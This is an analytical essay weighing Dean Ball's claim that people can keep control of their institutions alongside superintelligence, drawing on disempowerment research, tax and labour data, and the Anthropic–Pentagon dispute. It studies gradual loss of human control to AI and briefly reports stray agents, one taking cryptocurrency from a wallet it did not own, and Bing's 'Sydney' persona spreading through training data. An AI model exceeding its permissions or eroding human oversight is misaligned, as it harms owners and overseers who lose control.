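A dispute about Ball's motives broke out on X in July 2026, the month he started at OpenAI. Critics pointed to his incentives, and Ball said hostility had made the feedback he received useless.

The charge against Ball is that his employer, OpenAI, is building what his essay warns about. Altman's hope of making OpenAI the first big company with an AI chief executive strengthens the charge, since human primacy may give way there first. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, more broadly accuses AI companies of talking about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Ball wrote in August that humanity would have to settle these questions collectively, so a critic can fairly ask why OpenAI is pressing ahead before that has happened.

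The usual reply is that an argument's merits don't depend on who makes it. A brewer who says that moderate drinking is harmless may be right, and we can find out by studying drinkers rather than the brewer's finances. Most of Ball's case can be checked the same way. Anyone can study whether companies run by AI win customers from companies run by people, or whether the law can keep a human judge in court, without knowing who pays Ball.

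Ball's claim about what the industry believes rests partly on what he has heard from colleagues, which nobody else can check. The public statements of Musk and Altman support only part of the claim, so readers have to take some of it on trust. Ball's job gives him better access to the industry's beliefs than most critics have, but it also gives him an interest in how the public sees them.

Ball also has an incentive to conclude, as he does, that people can have superintelligence and keep control of their institutions, because that conclusion lets his employer, OpenAI, go on building it. If he had agreed with Mowshowitz that the only safe course is not to build it, he would have been arguing for an end to OpenAI's main project. Readers therefore have good reason to scrutinize his conclusion about control most closely. They have less reason to suspect his attack on the industry's fatalism,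 because it is unflattering to his colleagues.

Ball was concerned about power before OpenAI paid him. He was still introduced as a former White House staffer when, as Wiblin reports, he worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion. But an employer can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind, because it chooses whom to hire. OpenAI gave this post to someone who already thought superintelligence and human control were compatible, and it would have been much less likely to give it to someone who wanted the company to stop. Even if Ball is entirely sincere, OpenAI's website would still publish more essays like his than like Mowshowitz's.

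Ball's complaint about feedback has some merit, since a remark about his pay doesn't show which of his premises is false. But a hostile reader may also have found a mistake. If Ball stops listening to his angriest critics, he will hear less from the people who think OpenAI should not build superintelligence at all, whose objection his essay most needs to answer.

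## How could people lose control of their institutions if nobody seizes it?

The best case for the silent consensus begins with Ball's own theory of power, from the August launch post. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and had to bargain with them because they could withhold their help. Ball quoted the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that rulers have "nothing to support them" except opinion.

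Hume reasoned that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them. Even a tyrant who rules his subjects by force has to win over his own guards, because he can't hold down a city alone. Ball thinks AI may remove this limit on rulers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could do most of the work of officials, and data centres could replace wages as the state's source of revenue. Ball wrote that people can be on their way to disempowerment "even if the routine of voting for ...".

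Ball's warning depends on the difference between formal control, which is the legal right to decide, and effective control, which is the practical ability to understand, change or reverse a decision. A mayor who signs an AI system's flood plan has formal control of it, but she has little effective control if nobody at the town hall can tell her what moving one of the pumps would do.

Good historical evidence suggests that rulers' dependence on their people helped produce political rights. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) draws on earlier research to describe how European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", add the examples of South Korea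 and Taiwan, where democracy followed about two generations after autocratic governments invested in public education.

The effects of ending this dependence are much less certain, because no state has ever managed without its people's labour. Carvalho's closest small-scale example is the samurai, Japan's warrior class. After the Meiji restoration of 1868, peasant conscripts with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen, and the samurai soon lost their place in society. But the new army still consisted of people, so the state now depended on a different group. If machines replaced the conscripts too, the state would no longer need any such group.

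Through Ball's mechanism, most people could lose their influence to whoever owns the machines. But according to the silent consensus, the owners will lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. They consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, and easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

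Its example for the economy is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one almost anywhere in a rich country because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she has a job too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for more than a century roughly 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, most of the money would no longer go to workers. Households would have less to spend, and businesses would turn to customers who had more. For example, a house builder might find that the only remaining orders were for data centres.

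Employers would have several reasons to replace workers with AI even if none of them wanted people to lose control. The paper stresses competition between firms. Employers can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas each new surveyor takes years to train, and governments tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI. Expectations could speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

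The paper describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy. They might live on dividends or state payments and have better medicine than anyone has today, but most investment would serve purposes no person had chosen. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, so food could become scarce even if entertainment stayed almost free.

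Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model of wages, based on earlier economic simulations. It assumes that the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks they still do, and then collapse before automation is complete. The collapse follows from the assumptions, so the model isn't evidence that it will happen. But it shows that a labour market can be healthy in the early years and very bad later, which weakens Ball's argument from the slow growth of joblessness.

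Past machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. The paper's case therefore depends on AI eventually doing nearly all mental work, including the work people would otherwise move on to. Ball grants this forecast, though many economists would dispute it.

### Culture and the state

According to the argument about culture, ideas and customs spread from person to person and compete for followers. An idea that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, have almost disappeared. Because ideas need people to spread them, there is a rough limit on how harmful a successful idea can be. AI could loosen that limit if it came to write, select and pass on much of what people read. A destructive idea might then keep circulating after it had ruined the people who believed it. AI systems could also test thousands of versions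 of a message and keep the ones people find hardest to resist.

As one small piece of evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and all this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The behaviour thus survived through AI training although nobody had set out to preserve it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small, and the step from there to a culture that people can no longer influence is the most speculative part of their case.

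A legislator might ask an AI system which bill to propose, how to word it and what the existing law says. An oversight board might then need a second AI system to explain the first. The paper expects that a state that relied on AI in this way could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and that its AI systems, if properly controlled, would not build up their own power bases as officials sometimes do. Rival states would also feel pressure to keep up with one another. Voters might well reward a government for each step towards relying on AI, so people could lose power without anyone seizing it.

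In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could take over this much of government. We can't yet tell from experience whether they're right. Officials already use AI to draft and summarise documents, but people are still responsible for what those documents say.

A natural objection is that the different parts of society keep one another in check. If companies stop serving people, the state can regulate them, and if the state stops serving people, the public can protest. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one part of society can just as easily influence another for the worse. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and they would have more money to do it as they replaced more people.

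The paper also argues that a remedy in one part of society can create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and sends every household a monthly payment. This keeps people fed, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its money. A family that lives on the payment therefore has reason to hesitate before protesting against the government.

Companies clearly lobby for their interests. The idea that such effects would add up to a permanent loss of control is conjecture, because they would have to be stronger than everything that works against them, and nobody has measured either side.

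### Who pays for the state?

Tax records show that the United States government is still far from being able to fund itself from data centres. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), it collected $5,235 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion, and payroll taxes, which mainly fund pensions and health insurance for the old, brought in $1,748 billion. Together they made up 84% of revenue, while corporate income taxes supplied about 9%. The 84% overstates how much the government depends on people's work, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and on profits from selling shares. But wages are the largest part of the income taxed.

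The government is not yet getting a larger share of its revenue from companies either. In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, total receipts rose by $142 billion, and higher income and payroll tax receipts were a main reason. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported that corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion (24%) over the same period. They had also fallen in 2025, partly because a new law let companies deduct more of the cost of certain investments. If data centres count among those investments, the AI boom is for now reducing companies' taxes.

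Ball's mechanism requires a large change in where tax revenue comes from. By a rough calculation, if AI halved the revenue from income and payroll taxes, the government would lose $2.2 trillion. To replace that from companies alone, it would have to collect almost six times as much corporate tax as it did in 2025. Companies would then supply about half of its revenue.

Carvalho thinks that such a change would give AI companies great political power. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare, so the government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI industry over new taxes on companies and capital, and the industry would gain influence over how the money was spent. Other countries would be in a weaker position, because an American AI company could record its profits in a tax haven and pay them very little tax. If advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, he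 adds, the leading companies would have much less bargaining power, since they could no longer threaten to cut off a customer or a country. He presents the worst outcome as a "tail risk", an unlikely event with very severe consequences.

Some states live largely on income that takes few workers to produce, usually from oil or gas. Political scientists call them rentier states. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite without taxing anyone else, so they have less reason to educate the public or listen to it. Such countries tend to end up poorer and less free than their resources would suggest, a pattern known as the "resource curse". AI might have a similar effect, because it too needs a great deal of capital, and a few companies might end up owning most of it.

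The evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s through the end of that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they only fell from 263 to 109. Some political scientists attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to buy public support with schools and clinics. On this explanation, how a state with oil money treats its people depends on whether they can still threaten their rulers. AI could weaken that threat if it makes revolts easy to predict and suppress, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

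Norway is a more encouraging case. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research on oil discoveries has found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. It is also hard to tell how much harm oil itself does, since bad government may make a country dependent on oil by keeping other industries from prospering.

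Even the most extreme oil state only partly resembles what Ball describes, because it still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and a general can still refuse orders. Oil states therefore offer some evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' taxes, but they can't show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens at all.

### When the supplier refuses

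For soldiers and officials, Ball's mechanism concerns the ability to refuse an order. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls such refusals "implicit guardrails", meaning limits on power that no constitution mentions. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders, and a commander who knows this is less likely to attempt a coup. Employees asked to do something illegal can refuse or tell the press. Fisher argues that these limits disappear once machines do the work, and that each institution's leaders may then hold all of its power.

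Somebody still has to supply the machines, though, and a supplier can refuse too, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on the 26th.

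Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that the department's use of Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court, and on 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

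The dispute continues. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel measure under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's decision still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

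The Pentagon's demand doesn't show that it planned either of the prohibited uses. The Pentagon also had a serious argument of principle, since voters elect the government that commands the armed forces but don't elect Anthropic, and "any lawful use" still leaves the law to set the limits. The panel's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability also makes a supplier's refusal effective, so removing it also removes a check on the government.

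Another reason a supplier's refusal is a much weaker check than a soldier's is that a government needs only one willing company to get an AI system without restrictions. Governments have always been able to punish soldiers who disobey, but a commander who wants an army to fire on a crowd still needs thousands of people to go along. The essay *AI and Its Discontents* notes that other suppliers quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not, chief among them OpenAI, which hired Ball a few months later.

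The case is good evidence that governments will press for unrestricted use of AI, and that a single company has trouble stopping them. It is weaker evidence for the silent consensus, because people made every decision in it, and Hegseth was trying to increase his own control over AI rather than give it up.

### Would people let it happen?

Critics have attacked the idea of a slow, unresisted loss of control as bad sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, people watch their influence shrink and never organise effectively against it. Jedlička finds this implausible because societies reflect on what is happening to them, and conflict often changes their course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people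 may decline to walk through.

Jedlička also stresses that beliefs about AI have effects of their own. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. The belief that machines will inevitably take over could fulfil itself in the same way. But fear of a takeover could make one less likely, by leading people to strike, vote for restrictions or stop using AI at work. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the AI arrives.

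This is a convincing objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, because resistance sometimes fails and can also end in a government that nobody wanted. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because people would have to resist with the same votes, money and public debate that AI was already changing.

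A more practical reply is that voters can tax the owners of AI. They could do this even if nobody had a job, since the law gives people without jobs the same vote as everyone else. The federal budget offers some support for this reply, because much of it goes to people whose labour the government doesn't need. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve people past working age, cost $2,561 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than a third of all federal spending.

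The example has limits, because today's pensioners worked for decades and today's workers expect the same treatment when they retire. A government that stopped the payments would also have to rely on officials and police officers whose own parents received them. Pensioners' votes are therefore protected by the government's dependence on other people's work. If machines did that work, pensioners could still vote, but a government that ignored their votes would have less to fear.

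People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. If these companies became enormously profitable, anyone with a pension fund would own part of them. "Gradual Disempowerment" accepts that this could keep people prosperous, which is one way relative disempowerment might be quite comfortable. The benefits would depend on who owned the shares, and many people own none. Shares also protect people better from poverty than from loss of control. A nurse whose pension fund holds a thousandth of a percent of an AI company will receive dividends, but she won't decide what the company does. The directors won't decide either if the company's AI systems make decisions they can't follow.

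Taxes and ownership rules would be easiest to secure while the government still needs its people. The United States still collects most of its money from them and relies on human soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. Norway had democratic institutions before its oil money arrived, and American voters could likewise decide how to tax and share the profits of AI before their government depends on those profits.

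## Has AI displaced people more slowly than predicted?

Whether voters still have time to write such rules depends partly on how fast AI is displacing people. Ball argues that this is happening slowly. His evidence, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson, is his guess that believers in the silent consensus would have expected far more joblessness by now.

Public forecasts made between about 2016 and 2021 offer a better test. Ideally, these would be forecasts of how many jobs would be lost once AI could do certain things, because Ball's believer has already heard what AI can do in 2026.

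### What people forecast

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is the best-known forecast, though it is a little too old for this question. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". They judged 70 occupations by hand with the help of machine-learning specialists, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, using descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. They said explicitly that they weren't estimating how many jobs would actually disappear, since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their second decade ends in 2033, so even their estimate of what machines could do can't be fully judged yet.

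Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a much bolder prediction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still compete for radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

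Radiology is the best single case for Ball's view. Hinton foresaw that AI would be able to read scans and inferred that radiologists' jobs would disappear. The inference failed because reading scans is only part of the work. Radiologists also advise surgeons and decide which scan a patient needs. But radiology is only one profession, and Hinton chose it as an especially clear example.

Altman came closer to a general forecast in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and they did. He also wrote that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero" once sufficiently powerful AI joins the workforce. That hasn't happened so far. Average hourly pay in American companies was $38.10 in November 2026, 3% more than a year earlier. Altman could reply that today's AI is not yet powerful enough,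 and the forecast is hard to refute because he never said how powerful it had to be.

The largest set of written forecasts from those years counts against Ball. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 replied. Together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Asked instead about automating every job, they gave about 120 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, and the wording must have affected the answers a good deal. But neither answer implies mass unemployment by 2026. In a larger survey in 2023, the date for every task was earlier, at 2047, while the date for every job was still after 2100.

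The researchers in the 2016 survey underestimated how soon AI would gain some abilities. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but students were handing in ChatGPT's essays by early 2023. Ball could fairly say that they would have expected more disruption if they had known how fast AI would improve, though we can't tell how much more. Their answers about jobs suggest that many of them expected AI to replace workers only long after it could do their work, and they weren't chosen for believing in the silent consensus.

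Amodei's warning is more precise, but it is only eighteen months old. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by spring 2030 at the latest. Even 10% unemployment would mean about ten million more unemployed Americans than now.

Some believers haven't changed their forecast. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes a recent interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who predicted that nearly everyone on Earth will become permanently unemployable. She reports no date for the prediction, so a slow start doesn't refute it.

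Some prominent people did expect capable AI to displace workers quickly, and they were wrong about the speed. But the record doesn't show that believers in general expected this, so it supports a narrower claim than Ball's.

### American jobs in November 2026

Ball's claim about joblessness itself is better supported. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, many of whom do the kind of office work that AI does best, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. If AI were putting many professionals out of work, we would expect the graduate rate to be among the first figures to rise.

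The unemployment rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed the same and none of the extra people had found a job, unemployment would now be about 5.1%, higher than a year ago instead of lower.

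AI does not explain all of this. Some of the missing workers have retired, and only 328,000 people said in the survey that they had given up looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. The share of adults in the labour force has also barely changed since January, even though AI has improved a great deal. Economists disagree about how to read the report. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one.

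Employers are hiring few people and dismissing few, which Marketplace's *Unemployment numbers are near a 57-year low* (2026) calls a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Such a market is easier on established workers than on recent graduates looking for a job, so any early effect of AI is more likely to show up among the young.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on young workers. The three Stanford economists used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms, to follow the same group of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks. As a second measure,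 they used data on what people actually ask Anthropic's Claude to do.

They found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. By June 2026, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 89 young workers for every 100 they had employed in 2022, while the other three groups employed about 110. The reported gap is 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. In July 2025 it was 15%. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

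Most of the decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly as an aid. Software engineering, which Frey and Osborne had rated among the safer occupations, is now one of the fields exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. Neither high interest rates nor a slump in technology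 hiring easily explains both facts. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version came out, and the causes are still disputed.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so employers there may be hiring fewer young people across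 all types of jobs.

As Brookings explains, all these studies compare employment trends with scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI, and those scores cannot show whether a particular employer replaced anyone. A bank that stops recruiting trainees because it bought an AI system looks the same in the data as one that stops because it is closing branches.

The studies together suggest that AI is probably already depriving some young people of a first job, but has probably not yet reduced overall employment. The American decline of 11% over three and a half years is serious for the people affected, but far smaller than the fall of half that Amodei warned of.

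### How much can AI do?

Slow job losses are surprising only if AI is already very capable, as it is on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and that AI matched or beat professionals nearly half of the time on a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the discovery of the PHP flaws suggest that models have improved a lot since then.

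Companies still employ many people to do such work, partly because the jobs demand more than benchmarks test. Whoever sets a benchmark decides in advance what each task is and what counts as a good answer, while an office manager has to work out much of this herself. Scores also don't show how bad the failures are. An accountancy firm would gladly use a system that prepared half its tax returns as well as a partner could, but not if errors in some of the others landed its clients in court.

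Ball's believer would therefore probably have predicted far more joblessness from test scores alone than if they had also known about October's stray agents, such as the one that took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own.

### Why haven't more jobs gone?

One explanation is that AI still lacks abilities that most jobs require, such as working reliably without supervision. A model that gets each stage of a ten-stage job right nine times out of ten will finish the whole job without a mistake only about a third of the time, and somebody has to find the mistakes. The Stanford data fit this explanation fairly well, since young workers suffer most. Junior staff rely more on knowledge from books and courses, which AI has absorbed, while senior staff also have practical knowledge that nobody wrote down.

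Slow adoption would produce a similar pattern. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that nearly half of American workers use AI, but using it to tidy up an email is very different from reorganising a department around it. A firm that does reorganise can avoid the cost and bad feeling of dismissals by not replacing people who leave, which would show up as weak hiring.

Productivity figures also suggest that deep changes are still rare. If companies were replacing staff with AI on a large scale, output per hour of work would rise sharply. Official figures from November showed that it had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. This modest growth could mean either that AI isn't ready or that companies are slow to adopt it.

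A third possibility is that intelligence is only one of the things work requires. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski develop this idea in "The Eternal Complement", which appeared on Ball's blog on 1 October 2026 and was translated by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *OpenAI员工长文* (2026). In economics, two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that brilliant ideas and the means to carry them out are complements. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube to see further into space, whereas the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations from 14 countries.

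They call the unglamorous work of making such projects happen "institutional intelligence", and it includes the jobs of welders, accountants and insurers. AI has begun to make this work cheaper, so one person can now build what used to take a company. But if AI also produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the capacity to carry them out will become scarce again. A superintelligence might spend an afternoon designing experiments that take a century to run. Drug development already has this problem, since computers can propose thousands of candidates but a drug still has to go through trials on people.

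Asirvatham and Mokski leave open how severe the shortage will be. In what they call a "civilization of depth", AI reasons so well from existing evidence that it needs few new experiments. In a "civilization of width", nature is too complicated for that, and progress requires more and more laboratories, power stations and organisations to run them.

Recent jobs figures partly support this explanation. American manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and Rainey attributes part of the sector's November growth to massive investment in AI. For now, building AI creates manufacturing and installation work.

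The essay gives weaker grounds for expecting people to stay employed permanently. A shortage of laboratories slows down machines as well as people, but it doesn't follow that people will staff the laboratories. Asirvatham and Mokski expect AI to do institutional work as well as come up with ideas. They think people will still have a role, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that more gets done when everyone specialises in what they are least bad at compared with others. Suppose an AI system is a thousand times better than a person at designing experiments but only twice as good at inspecting equipment. As long as computing power is limited, it makes sense to use the AI for design and leave the inspecting to people. People would then have work, but good pay isn't guaranteed, and the inspectors wouldn't choose which experiments to run.

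The remaining explanation is that customers want a person, as Altman predicted patients would. Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month over the year to October, almost half of all net job growth in the United States, but this is weak evidence of a preference for people because the population is ageing and no machine can yet wash a patient or change a dressing. A better test would be how many customers still pay for a person when AI provides the same service equally well at a lower price.

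These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks necessary abilities | Losses spread from junior to senior staff soon after models can work reliably without supervision | Only until AI improves |
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | New firms employ far fewer people than old ones for the same sales, and losses continue even if AI stops improving | Probably for years, perhaps decades |
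| Work needs physical resources and people to carry it out | Jobs and pay grow in construction, laboratories and clinical trials while office work shrinks | Until robots and AI can do that work too |
| Customers want human service | People pay extra for a person even where AI is as good | Possibly for good, unless tastes change |

The evidence so far is strongest for the first two causes, but both are likely to fade. This is a problem for Ball's argument, which depends on a lasting cause. A lack of ability will no longer slow displacement once AI is better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A preference for human service could last until then, but it protects the jobs of nurses and teachers better than those of the people who run hospitals and schools.

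### Jobs and power

Even if we could fully explain the employment figures, we would learn little about who directs society. The US Congress has 535 members, and about 870 federal judges hold their posts for life. If AI systems took all of those jobs, Americans would lose control of two branches of their government, but the unemployment rate would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, too little to show in the monthly jobs report.

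People can also all have jobs and still have very little say. The Soviet Union claimed to have abolished unemployment in 1930, and for decades its citizens had jobs but couldn't vote the Communist Party out. Ball would presumably answer that the party still needed their labour. But that argument depends on how much workers could gain by refusing to work, which a count of jobs doesn't measure.

The labour share comes closer to what Ball's theory of power requires, because it measures how much of national income still goes to workers as wages and benefits. It has been falling, and reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) notes that the records begin in 1947 and that the figure was 63.9% in early 2000. A different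 measure, which divides workers' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, shows the same trend. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline in labor's share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it, although a believer in the silent consensus could point to these figures as the disempowerment that Ball says is behind schedule. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001 in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the fall since 2000 happened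 well before ChatGPT's release.

AI could have contributed to the recent part of the fall in the labour share, though not necessarily through lost jobs. Corporate profits rose by 9% in one quarter in the spring of 2026. An investment boom can make profits grow faster than wages, which lowers the labour share even if nobody loses their job. Workers are also gaining little from low unemployment. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

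The labour share measures only money. A union can win its members higher pay while the company hands its planning to an AI system, and a town can vote to cut its officials' wages without giving up any control. No official statistic tests Ball's broader claim about disempowerment. Testing it would require sampling decisions, such as refused loans, cancelled benefits and dismissals, and finding out how many a person could still explain and reverse.

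## What if companies run by AI beat companies run by people?

We might learn who will direct companies from competition between them, but not from employment figures. Ball conceded at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned. The Harvard Crimson doesn't quote him listing the tenets he meant.

An autonomous company here is one where AI systems make nearly all the decisions, from prices to strategy, and people at most own it or do its physical work. An airline whose planes fly on autopilot is not autonomous, because people still choose the routes and buy the planes.

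Four principles of liberalism, the tradition of individual rights and government by consent, matter most for business. Free competition lets anyone enter a trade and win customers from existing companies. Freedom of contract lets adults make any agreement the law allows. Private property lets owners decide what to do with what they own, and limited government confines the state to defined powers. Under these principles, an owner may put an AI system in charge of her company and customers may choose to buy from it, and none of the principles protects a human manager's job.

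### The price of a human check

Competition could remove people from decisions even if nobody wanted that. In an invented example, a lender's AI system decides 100,000 loan applications a year and gets 200 of them (0.2%) wrong. Having staff review every decision costs $5 each and catches half of the errors, so the lender spends $500,000 to prevent 100 errors, or $5,000 per error. If an error costs the lender $3,000 on average, review loses it $200,000 a year, and a rival that skips review can offer cheaper loans.

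Now suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors. Review still costs $5 a decision, but an equally skilled reviewer now catches only ten errors a year, so preventing each one costs $50,000.

If some applicants go elsewhere while they wait for a person to review their applications, and this costs the lender an average of $3 per application, the full cost of review rises to $8.

| Invented case | Cost of review per decision | Errors caught per 100,000 decisions | Review pays if an error costs the company more than |
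|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI system | $5 | 100 | $5,000 |
| AI errs a tenth as often | $5 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Original AI system, with delay | $8 | 100 | $8,000 |
| AI errs a tenth as often, with delay | $8 | 10 | $80,000 |

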